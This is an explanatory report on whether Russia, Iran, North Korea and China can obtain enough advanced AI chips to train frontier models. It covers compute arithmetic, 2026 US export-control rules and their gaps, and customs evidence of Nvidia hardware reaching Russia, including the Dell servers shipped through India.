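# Advanced chips in sanctioned states, and whether military AI gains there lead to frontier AI

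## Computing power for frontier AI and the states cut off from it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models on very large numbers of specialised processors, and the United States and its allies forbid almost all sales of such processors to Russia, Iran and North Korea (the sanctioned states). China faces narrower limits, so it can buy some advanced chips, and it also makes its own. It is the only country of the four that could plausibly supply the other three.

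People disagree about how far the bans keep the sanctioned states from frontier AI, because chips still reach these states and their weapons are improving, which both seem to suggest that the bans have limited effect. According to a Bloomberg analysis of trade data cited in GZERO Media's *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia*, a Mumbai pharmaceutical company sold Russian firms more than 1,000 Dell servers with Nvidia H100 processors between April and August 2024. KSE (2026), a trade tracker from the Kyiv School of Economics, calls China's role in supplying Russia with export-controlled goods critical. The drones these states field also carry more AI than they did a few years ago.

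Neither a shipment of advanced chips nor a drone that navigates without satellite signals shows that a sanctioned state is approaching the frontier. How much a shipment helps depends on the number and grade of the chips, whether anyone can connect them into one machine, and how the result compares with what frontier developers use. Such a drone runs a small model, which an engineer may have trained on a single workstation.

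### Chips, memory and links

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic that large models need. The usual reference is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that the supply chain is very narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all of the leading chips, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of their high-bandwidth memory. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines for the finest features. A state that cannot buy AI chips will therefore find it very hard to build them.

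SemiAnalysis' *AI inference* distinguishes training, which changes a model's parameters (also called weights), from inference, which uses them to process new input. A frontier training run processes a huge body of data and ties up a vast number of chips for weeks or months, but one copy of the finished model can run on a few dozen chips or fewer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a government with a few hundred chips can run a strong foreign model that it could never have trained. A capable chatbot in Russia or Iran is therefore weak evidence that the country can train one. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware and models, finds that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the level chosen.

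Memory limits what chips can do, so counting them is not enough to measure computing power. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 3.35 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so holding it takes 13 H100s, before any working data. Memory also limits speed. An H100 that has to read its whole memory to produce the next piece of text can do so at most about 42 times a second, however fast its arithmetic. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum analysis, uses read times of this kind to estimate how large a model developers can serve at a tolerable speed.

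Memory also improves more slowly than computing performance. An older Epoch AI study, reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, estimated that memory size and speed double about every four years, compared with every 2.3 years for computing performance. Memory is currently Huawei's main bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 is 73 times Huawei's.

The links between chips also matter. A cluster is a large group of AI chips with connections fast enough for them to train one model together. Each chip processes its share of the data or the model, then exchanges results with the others before the next step begins. This repeats throughout the run, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. Inside a server, Nvidia's NVLink connects H100s with seven times the bandwidth of the standard PCIe 5.0 connection. Between servers, developers use specialised networks. Microsoft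 trained its MAI-Base-1 model on 8,192 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips at one site, all on a single InfiniBand network, as Lockwood describes. A thousand H100s scattered over fifty Russian companies may be useful to those companies, but they lack the fast connections needed to train one model together.

### The training-compute formula

Analysts measure computing power, or compute, in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is its FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The compute that goes into a training run is then a product of four numbers:

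**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds**

The third number accounts for everything that keeps chips below their advertised speed, such as breakdowns and time spent waiting for memory or other chips. A common assumption is 40%.

If a state ran 1,000 H100s in one well-built cluster for 90 days, the run would last about 7.8 million seconds. Each H100 has a peak speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. At 40% of that peak, the run would yield 1,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

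Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1, which uses 35 billion parameters for any one token (a word or piece of a word), on roughly 33.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100s could in theory do that much computation in three and a half months if they ran at 40% of their peak throughout, but a team under sanctions might not be able to sustain that rate.

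A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, and halving the precision roughly doubles it. An analyst who applies the 8-bit peak to a 16-bit run, assuming the same share of peak speed, will therefore overstate the computation by a factor of about two.

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second on paper, divided by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has an estimated capacity of 1.6 × 10²⁰ such operations per second, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same conversion but cautions that operations per second are an incomplete measure. Two sites with equal totals can differ widely in memory and in the links between chips,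 and so in the models they can train.

### The frontier in late 2026

Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), had the largest training run for which there is a reasonably firm figure, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. As a rough check, that many chip-hours at full 8-bit speed would give 1.75 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the two estimates imply that the chips achieved about 29% of their 8-bit peak, or about 57% of their 16-bit peak. The same run would take seven weeks on 200,000 H100s and 28 years on 1,000.

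Outsiders can only guess at the training compute of newer models. A calculation in the forum discussion *My picture of the present in AI* assumes 200,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak for three months, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP as a plausible figure for Anthropic's Mythos and for the OpenAI model then codenamed Spud. Nesov gives the same number for the 2026 frontier and projects 2 × 10²⁸ for 2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates rest on assumptions about the hardware available to the companies, not on anything the companies disclosed about the runs. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models, though it noted that the long-run trend of about fivefold growth a year since 2020 would put them at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. That seems a fair working figure, though it could easily be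 off by a factor of two or three. The 1,000-chip cluster in the example would need around forty years to perform that much computation.

The size of the largest sites is easier to establish, because satellites can photograph cooling equipment and companies file for permits. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record size for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its later count shows the same pace.

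| Date | Largest known AI data centre | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 |

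The State of AI Report's widely used *Compute Index* correctly lists Colossus 1 at 200,000 H100-class chips, but that figure is no longer the right benchmark for frontier computing power. The index, with data to October 2026, also lists Colossus 2 at 550,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each worth more than two H100s. Comparing a smuggled consignment with Colossus 1 rather than Colossus 2 therefore overstates its size relative to the frontier about sevenfold.

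These totals are upper limits on the size of a single training cluster, because Epoch AI counts buildings up to about ten kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them, and several companies share Colossus 2. Actual training runs have used far less than a whole modern site. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024, by Epoch AI's count, and Microsoft's 8,192 GB200s are equivalent to roughly 20,000 H100s. A serious training effort therefore needs at least the low tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, and one at the frontier needs a few hundred thousand.

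Money and electricity are also constraints. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the capital cost of the Colossus 2 site at $35.8 billion in August 2026, when it had computing power equivalent to 1.1 million H100 chips and its computing equipment drew 946 megawatts. As recently as March 2025, the leading machine had cost an estimated $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

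If a state's stock of chips stops growing, its computing power relative to the largest AI computing site halves every seven months. Its chips also age. Epoch AI found that a leading chip design typically trains its last frontier model 3.9 years after release, so the H100, released in 2022, is now at about the end of its use for training frontier models, though it remains very useful for nearly everything else.

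One objection is that more compute does not guarantee a more capable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Better methods can make up for some missing chips. But frontier companies use a great deal of compute on experiments to develop those methods, so a state short of chips will also be short of better methods unless it can copy what others publish.

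### Three grades of hardware

News reports of "Nvidia chips" in Russia or Iran can refer to three quite different products.

Only data-centre AI chips, such as the H100 and Huawei's Ascend series, count towards the yardstick above. They have large, fast memory and links designed for clusters, and they come in heavy servers that need a lot of power and cooling.

Consumer graphics cards go into gaming PCs and workstations. The strongest, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory and draws 575 watts, according to Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026). Five of them roughly match one H100 on 16-bit arithmetic. However, they lack NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between chips, and it would take 32 cards just to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Such cards are good for training image-recognition networks and running mid-sized open-weight models, which covers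 much of what a drone programme needs, but they are very poorly suited to training a frontier model.

Edge modules, such as Nvidia's Jetson, are small computers that typically draw between a few watts and a few tens of watts. They run already trained models inside devices such as drones and cameras. A module found in drone wreckage shows that the drone's maker could get a cheap, widely sold part and had a trained network to run on it, but not where that network was trained. Jetsons cannot substitute for a training cluster, however many a state acquires.

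Customs codes and press headlines often lump the grades together, and a shipment worth a few million dollars could be any of them.

### Russia, Iran, North Korea and China

All four countries are on the US list of arms-embargoed states (Country Group D:5). In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI hardware policy, names China, Russia, North Korea and the arms-embargoed countries as targets of the chip controls. The four otherwise have little in common. Russia has an economy of more than two trillion dollars a year, large software companies and good mathematicians, but it has long relied on foreign technology. Foreign products accounted for 64% of its software spending around the time of the first Western sanctions in 2014, and The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that it is now replacing its dependence on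 US technology with dependence on Chinese technology. Iran is several times poorer. It has many engineers and a drone industry that exports, but no plant that could make an advanced chip. Outside estimates put North Korea's annual output at around thirty billion dollars, less than the price of Colossus 2.

China is a different case. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up there, including chips China makes itself, compared with 72% in the United States. China's own production is still small, and Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about one-eighteenth the size of Colossus 2. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median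 of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in the country. A ban alone therefore does not prove that a country has few chips, at least where the buyers are rich and numerous.

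## What the export rules forbid and what they leave open

The American bans on selling AI chips to Russia, Iran and North Korea apply to most foreign sellers as well as American ones. China faces looser rules, and until November 2026 US export controls did not stop its companies from renting computing power in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is in charge of most of these rules, issued three important decisions on AI chips in 2026. They also matter for the sanctioned states, because the new limits on rented computing power cover every D:5 country and because chips sold to China could serve Russian or Iranian customers.

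### The bans on Russia, Iran and North Korea

On 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BIS began to require licences for most controlled electronics, computers and aviation goods sent to Russia, and announced that it would refuse nearly all applications. It also applied a "foreign direct product rule" to the whole country. Under this rule, a chip made outside the United States falls under American law if it was made with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. Practically every advanced chip plant uses American machines, so US controls can apply even to a processor made in Taiwan for a European designer. BIS exempted countries that adopted similar controls.

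At first these controls mainly covered advanced goods. In May 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to three whole chapters of the customs tariff, which cover machinery, electrical equipment and instruments. Consumer graphics cards and edge modules are in those chapters, so much the same rules now apply to all three grades of AI hardware exported to Russia.

The European Union amended Regulation 833/2014 on 25 February 2022 to ban the sale or supply of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) and advanced electronics to anyone in Russia, directly or indirectly. EU law binds people and companies in the EU, but it has no general equivalent of the American claim to control goods made in foreign factories. The EU instead requires exporters of sensitive goods to include a clause forbidding resale to Russia in many of their foreign contracts. In October 2025 it also banned the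 supply of certain AI and high-performance computing services to Russian organisations.

Iran has been under a broad US trade embargo since 1995. Americans may not send goods, technology or services there, or sell to a buyer in another country if they know the goods will go on to Iran. The ban on services bars American cloud companies from renting AI chips to Iranian customers, though it has exceptions for personal communications. In February 2023, after Russia began using Iranian drones in Ukraine, BIS applied a foreign direct product rule to Iran as well. It covers many ordinary electronic parts of the kind found in those drones.

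UN Security Council Resolution 2397, adopted in December 2017, forbids all states to supply North Korea with goods in chapters 84 and 85 of the customs tariff, which include computers and integrated circuits. A separate US embargo covers services as well as goods. China and Russia both voted for the resolution and are bound by it, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored compliance. Selling chips to North Korea is still illegal, but such sales are now harder for outsiders to detect.

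| Country | Data-centre AI chips from the US | Consumer cards and edge modules from the US | Compute rented from a data centre inside the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Near-total ban | Near-total ban | No general ban, but many customers are off limits |
| Iran | Embargo | Embargo, with exceptions for personal communications devices | Ban, with exceptions for personal communications |
| North Korea | Embargo | Embargo | Ban |
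| China | Licence needed; case-by-case review up to the H200 class | Mostly free, except the strongest cards | Legal for most companies |

### Threats against third parties

A Chinese company does not break Chinese law by selling chips to Russia in violation of US export rules. The US government's influence over such a company depends on what the company still needs from the United States.

The best-known example concerns SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. In March 2022 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, told the *New York Times* that if SMIC sold chips to Russia in breach of the controls, the United States could essentially shut the company down by cutting off its American equipment and software. Since December 2020 SMIC had been on the Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. But BIS had kept its strictest treatment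 for tools needed to make the most advanced chips. SMIC could still get licences for much of the equipment it used to make older ones, so it had a large business to lose.

Under an executive order of December 2023, the Treasury can also cut off a foreign bank's accounts in the United States, and with them its access to dollars, if the bank handles significant transactions for Russia's military industry. This can put pressure on a new trading company in Hong Kong through its bank, which almost certainly wants to keep that access even if the company has no interest in American goods.

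Such threats work best on large companies with a lot of American business. They are weaker against Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019 and has already had to do without most American supplies. The SMIC warning is also poor evidence that such threats work, because SMIC might have had little interest in the small Russian market anyway.

Washington also has to consider how Beijing will respond. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, so listed companies could no longer buy through unlisted subsidiaries. China answered with sweeping limits on rare earth exports (Tan, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, 2026), and both sides then backed down for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since suspended the affiliates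 rule until 10 January 2027.

### January 2026: H200-class chips for China

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Calculating TPP from its 16-bit speed gives the same result.

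The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Until then, BIS's default was to deny licences to export such chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, is below both limits. Nvidia's newer B200, from the Blackwell generation, exceeds the first limit with a TPP of about 36,000.

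The conditions are strict as written. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

Russia, Iran and North Korea gained nothing directly, since the presumption of denial still applies to them. Because a Chinese buyer might let them use its chips over the internet, the rule requires the buyer to screen its remote users and the applicant to give BIS a list of remote users from eight places, including all three countries. Verifying that a Chinese data centre keeps such a promise after delivery is much harder than verifying the speed of a chip in an American laboratory.

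### 31 May: foreign subsidiaries

Since November 2023, companies with headquarters in a D:5 country have needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they want to install them. The requirement also covers their foreign subsidiaries, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration moved part of this requirement into its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that scheme, exporters had reason to wonder whether subsidiaries still needed a licence.

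The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that the license requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and had applied all along. In June, the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the requirement also covers servers and other products containing the chips.

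Chinese companies may have bought a great deal of hardware during that year of doubt. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* cites a *South China Morning Post* report that Chinese AI companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. One of the newspaper's sources put the number of servers in the hundreds of thousands, but a single unnamed source is weak evidence for so large a figure. The buyers reportedly considered the purchases legal, which is hard to reconcile with BIS's position that the licence requirement never lapsed. Even so, BIS told genuine data-centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using the chips they had.

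### The November rule on rented compute

None of this prevented Chinese companies from renting chips. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As examples of such rentals, Tan lists a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company.

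It hardly matters who owns the chips used to train a model. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them. But a weapon that must keep working when its radio link fails needs a chip on board.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has been in force since 19 November. Because of an executive order on terminology, it uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI", so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip. Unusually, the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

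Under the central provision, anyone who exports, re-exports or hands over advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre outside the United States that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS reviews these applications case by case. The rule covers Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean customers, although other sanctions often forbid business with the last three anyway.

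"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains. In H100s, that comes to:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s**

The same allowance covers about 330 B200s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would exceed it about seven times over, and Tencent's 15,000 about 45 times.

The threshold is low compared with what frontier training requires. A customer with 758 H100s would need more than fifty years to complete a current frontier training run. But it could finish a run the size of Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 in about four and a half months, and it would have more than enough computing power to adapt existing models or train image-recognition networks for drones.

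BIS counts "linked" data centres together, so operators cannot get round the limit just by splitting a customer's computing between them. Sites are linked if their network connections let them share work and data as a single whole. A company might lawfully rent a little under the threshold at each of several unconnected sites, but it would then lack the fast links that a large training run needs. The threshold and the method of adding up sites could still change, as public comments are open until 19 January 2027 and Morrison Foerster expects both to be among the main subjects.

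The rule also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers only after its chips have arrived. It still applies if the chips are built into a foreign product, because BIS has ruled out the exemption that other export rules give to foreign products with a small enough share of American content. Data centres that already served D:5 customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

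BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users of social media and online shops. The exemption is large because ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, runs some of the largest recommender systems in the world. It is also hard to police, because the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, and cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run.

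A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to American companies' own facilities in those countries don't need this licence if the exporter reports them. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules, so its pressure on third parties now extends to governments as well as companies. Another change makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to show that a foreign factory may make advanced processors for them.

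BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced. The rule would have created the first US export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models.

### What the rules leave open

The most obvious gap is in the United States. A sale of chips to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, so BIS has few means to control who rents them. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that about 13% of the American AI compute that China uses remotely is in the United States. ByteDance probably uses most of that. The center expects it to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Even the low figure is many times the threshold that applies abroad. The House of Representatives has passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let BIS treat remote access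 as an export whether the chips are in the United States or abroad. Iranian and North Korean customers cannot lawfully rent chips this way, because the embargoes on their countries already cover services. Americans may not deal with the many Russian companies and banks under blocking sanctions, and a 2024 order bars some cloud-based business software, but there is no general ban on renting computing power to a Russian company.

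The rules also leave small rentals abroad open. The November rule requires no licence for rentals of up to about 758 H100s, and a data centre has little reason to ask about the ultimate parent company of a customer that stays below that level.

Export law cannot switch off chips that are already in the sanctioned states. Governments can use it to punish the people who sent the chips and to make spare parts and replacements harder to find.

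BIS considers some of China's own chips subject to US export rules. In May 2025 it warned that Huawei's Ascend processors had probably been made in breach of US controls, and that anyone using them without permission risked a penalty. In the agency's view, selling Ascends to Moscow would therefore violate American law. But a Chinese seller with no American suppliers, customers or bank accounts has little to fear from US penalties. The main limit on such sales is how many chips China can spare.

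These rules do not stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model. Published technology generally falls outside US export controls, and even the AI Diffusion Rule would not have restricted openly released weights. A sanctioned state can therefore lawfully obtain a model trained on hardware it is barred from buying.

### Do the rules bind?

There are good reasons to think the export rules work, at least against large purchases. Very few companies make leading AI chips, and all of them depend on American technology or customers. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Chinese companies have also changed their plans because of the rules, signing multi-year contracts for computing in Malaysia or Japan when they would presumably rather own the chips at home. And a frontier cluster is too large to hide easily, while smugglers best avoid detection by keeping their operations small.

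The argument that enforcement is too weak rests mainly on evidence from China. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from a Washington think tank, argues that smuggling has probably been large enough to significantly undermine the controls, and that China's long history of evading US technology restrictions has rarely led to penalties. According to the paper, only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. That figure reflects Chinese developers' demand for American hardware, but it doesn't measure smuggling, since they could buy some chips legally and rent others.

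Exporters are supposed to trace their chips to the final user. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, finds that enforcement still has gaps and calls for stricter checks on intermediaries. BIS also has too few people. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, that physical shipments alone already strain the agency. The November rule adds rented compute to BIS's work and leaves most of the vetting to cloud companies, which lose revenue when they turn customers away. Rogelberg reports that, after the rule came out, analysts at SemiAnalysis still expected the big Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029. This suggests the analysts expect BIS to grant many licences, or the companies to find ways around the rule.

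There is strong evidence of weak enforcement in China, where smuggled chips may make up about a third of all AI compute, but it applies only partly to the sanctioned states. Chinese buyers had tens of billions of dollars to spend and large data-centre industries nearby in Southeast Asia. Russia has much less of both, and Iran and North Korea have even less. But these three states need far fewer chips for military purposes than China needs for frontier models, and a control that stops half of shipments would barely slow a programme that can run on a few hundred processors.

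## What customs records show about chips reaching Russia

A Russian company that imports a banned Nvidia chip may break American or European law, but not Russian law. In 2022 the Russian government legalised imports of many foreign brands without the brand owner's consent. Importers therefore have little reason to hide such chips from Russian customs, though the people who send them from abroad often have reason to. That makes customs records the best public evidence of what has reached the country, at least for declared goods.

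### How investigators read a declaration

A customs declaration typically gives a product code, a short description, the weight and value of the goods, their country of origin, and the names of the sender and recipient. The first six digits of the code mean the same thing in nearly every country. Codes beginning with 8542 cover integrated circuits, 8471 covers computers, and 8473 covers computer parts. An H100 inside a server is declared as part of a computer, so anyone who counts only goods under 8542 will miss it. No international code separates AI servers from ordinary ones, so investigators have to search the descriptions for a brand or model name.

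The declared value helps identify the product. A "graphics card" worth $500 is almost certainly for gaming, and one worth $30,000 is almost certainly a data-centre chip. Investigators can also compare the company names with sanctions lists and company registers, as the Finnish public broadcaster Yle did in 2024. According to The Moscow Times' *Finnish Firms Selling High-Tech Goods to Russian Buyers* (2024), Yle found at least 20 companies in Finland that sold high-tech goods to Russia or arranged such sales, and it linked nine of their Russian customers to the defence industry or the intelligence services.

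Russia no longer publishes detailed trade statistics, so economists use its trading partners' export figures, known as mirror statistics. *High-priority battlefield items and television sets* (Korhonen and Simola, 2024), written for the Bank of Finland, uses this method. Mirror statistics show how much a country reports selling to Russia under each customs code, but not the buyers or the chip models. Journalists who want those details generally turn to commercial firms that compile individual customs declarations.

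False declarations can make both kinds of data inaccurate. In May 2026, Finnish Customs sent prosecutors a case in which a company had exported 135 trucks and 29 trailers, supposedly through Russia to Kazakhstan or Türkiye. Willkie's *Finnish Customs recommends prosecution of company suspected of violating Russia sanctions* (2026) reports that investigators found a Russian importer had cleared the vehicles into Russia. Finland's export statistics would have listed the wrong destination, while the Russian import records gave the right one.

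A declaration can also be true without showing the final buyer. Ukrinform's *Finland probing company suspected of selling sanctioned goods to Russia* describes another Finnish case, in which a company bought processors and other components worth nearly €2.7 million in the United States, Europe and China. It sent some directly to Russia and resold others to firms in the EU and Hong Kong. A sale to Hong Kong looks like ordinary trade unless someone traces where the goods went next.

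Vague product descriptions can distort even Russia's own customs figures. Those figures showed a 95% fall in imports of Intel processors in 2024, yet the Russian computer maker Rikor said it bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30% more than the year before. TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) cites an industry executive who attributed the discrepancy to customs descriptions that often omitted the word "processor". One company's purchases cannot disprove a national fall, but a fall of 95% is hard to believe when a large buyer reports growth. A search by product name probably undercounts in the same way.

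### Yle's count of Nvidia products

On 5 December 2026, Yle's investigative unit, MOT, published the broadest count so far of Nvidia goods in Russian trade. It found that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million worth (about $108 million) since February 2022 from more than 300 suppliers. Most of the goods were already under American or European sanctions when they were shipped to Russia. Nvidia itself does not sell to Russia, and TechSpot reports that the company did not answer Yle's question about how it keeps its products out of the country.

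Most of the 300 suppliers appear only once in the records. Nearly 80 of the 300, about a quarter, have ended up on American or European sanctions lists. Sanctioning a trading company that has already made its only delivery does little to stop the trade, though it may make the next company's bank more cautious. A single appearance does not prove that a company was a disposable front. It may have sold other brands to the same customer, and the same people may control several of the firms.

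The average supplier sold about $360,000 worth:

**$108 million ÷ 300 ≈ $360,000**

That is a little more than the price of one server with eight H100s. A few large traders probably account for much of the total, so the typical supplier likely sold less than a server's worth. This looks like a trade in boxes of cards and modules, with perhaps a few servers, and very little like the purchase of a large cluster.

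The share of data-centre chips in the total is unknown, because the press accounts of Yle's findings do not separate them from consumer graphics cards and edge modules, and all three can carry the Nvidia name. Ukrainian investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson edge modules in Russian weapons, so at least some of the trade must be in the cheapest grade.

The Finnish part of the trade is small but shows how indirect the routes can be. Luminor, a company in Vantaa, supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg firm under EU sanctions. Petryszyn (2026), in *Rosja kupiła sprzęt NVIDII za ponad 100 mln euro mimo sankcji*, reports that prosecutors have charged Luminor's chief executive with sanctions violations, which he denies. The papers for another delivery to Mayak list a second Finnish company, Finnlife, as the agent that arranged the transport, but RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased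 more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* reports that those goods came from Türkiye.

Finnlife's owner says that its goods were not on the sanctions lists and that EU customs authorities cleared every shipment. The customs data do not show whether the sanctions covered the cargo from Türkiye, because they describe it only as Nvidia computer equipment and give no precise model number.

### The Dell servers of 2024

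The largest known shipment of AI chips to Russia went through India rather than China. *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, Bloomberg, October 2024) reports that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, sent 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. The article uses data from two trade-tracking firms, ImportGenius and NBD. Two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S, imported the servers, which were worth $300 million.

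The XE9680 is an AI server that holds eight accelerators, from either Nvidia or AMD. Specifications were available for 998 of the servers, and all 998 had Nvidia H100s. The other 113 may have had H100s or AMD chips.

The declared price suggests that these were complete machines, since empty cases would have been far cheaper. At $300 million for 1,111 servers, each cost about $270,000, close to the average price of $260,000 that TechSpot gave at the time. Eight H100s at $30,000 apiece come to $240,000, which leaves a plausible sum for the rest of the server. The declared price includes no obvious premium for evading sanctions, although the final customers may have paid the trading companies much more.

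Other records show part of the route. The paperwork for at least 834 of the servers listed Malaysia as the country of origin, and Indian import data show that 1,407 servers of the same model arrived from Malaysia between March and August 2024. If Shreya's servers all came from that supply, at most about a fifth of it stayed in India. Lin and colleagues could make this comparison because the model name appeared in both the import and export records. With product codes alone, they could not have distinguished these shipments from India's ordinary computer trade.

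Shreya was an unusual trader in AI hardware, but it had long-standing ties to Russia. Euromaidan Press' *Indian pharma company channels sanctioned AI servers used by military to Russia* (2024) says that the company was founded in Moscow in 1995 and began shipping technology there in September 2022, at first to companies that the United States later sanctioned. Dell said it had stopped sales and support in Russia in February 2022. Shreya's exports were legal in India, which has not joined the Western sanctions, but they may have broken US law, because American re-export rules apply to H100 servers wherever they are.

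### Can both totals be right?

The Dell servers arrived within five months and cost almost three times as much as all the Nvidia products Yle counted in more than four years of trade. If Yle's count included the servers, one of the two figures would have to be wrong.

The most likely explanation is that Yle did not count the Dell XE9680 servers. A search of customs records for Nvidia products will find graphics cards, edge modules and accelerators sold on their own. An importer would normally declare the XE9680 as a Dell product, even though the Nvidia chips inside make up most of its price. TechSpot also treats the Indian shipments as separate from Yle's total. Alternatively, the two investigations may have used databases with different gaps, or the servers may have entered Russia under a description that Yle's search missed. In any of these cases, both figures can be correct.

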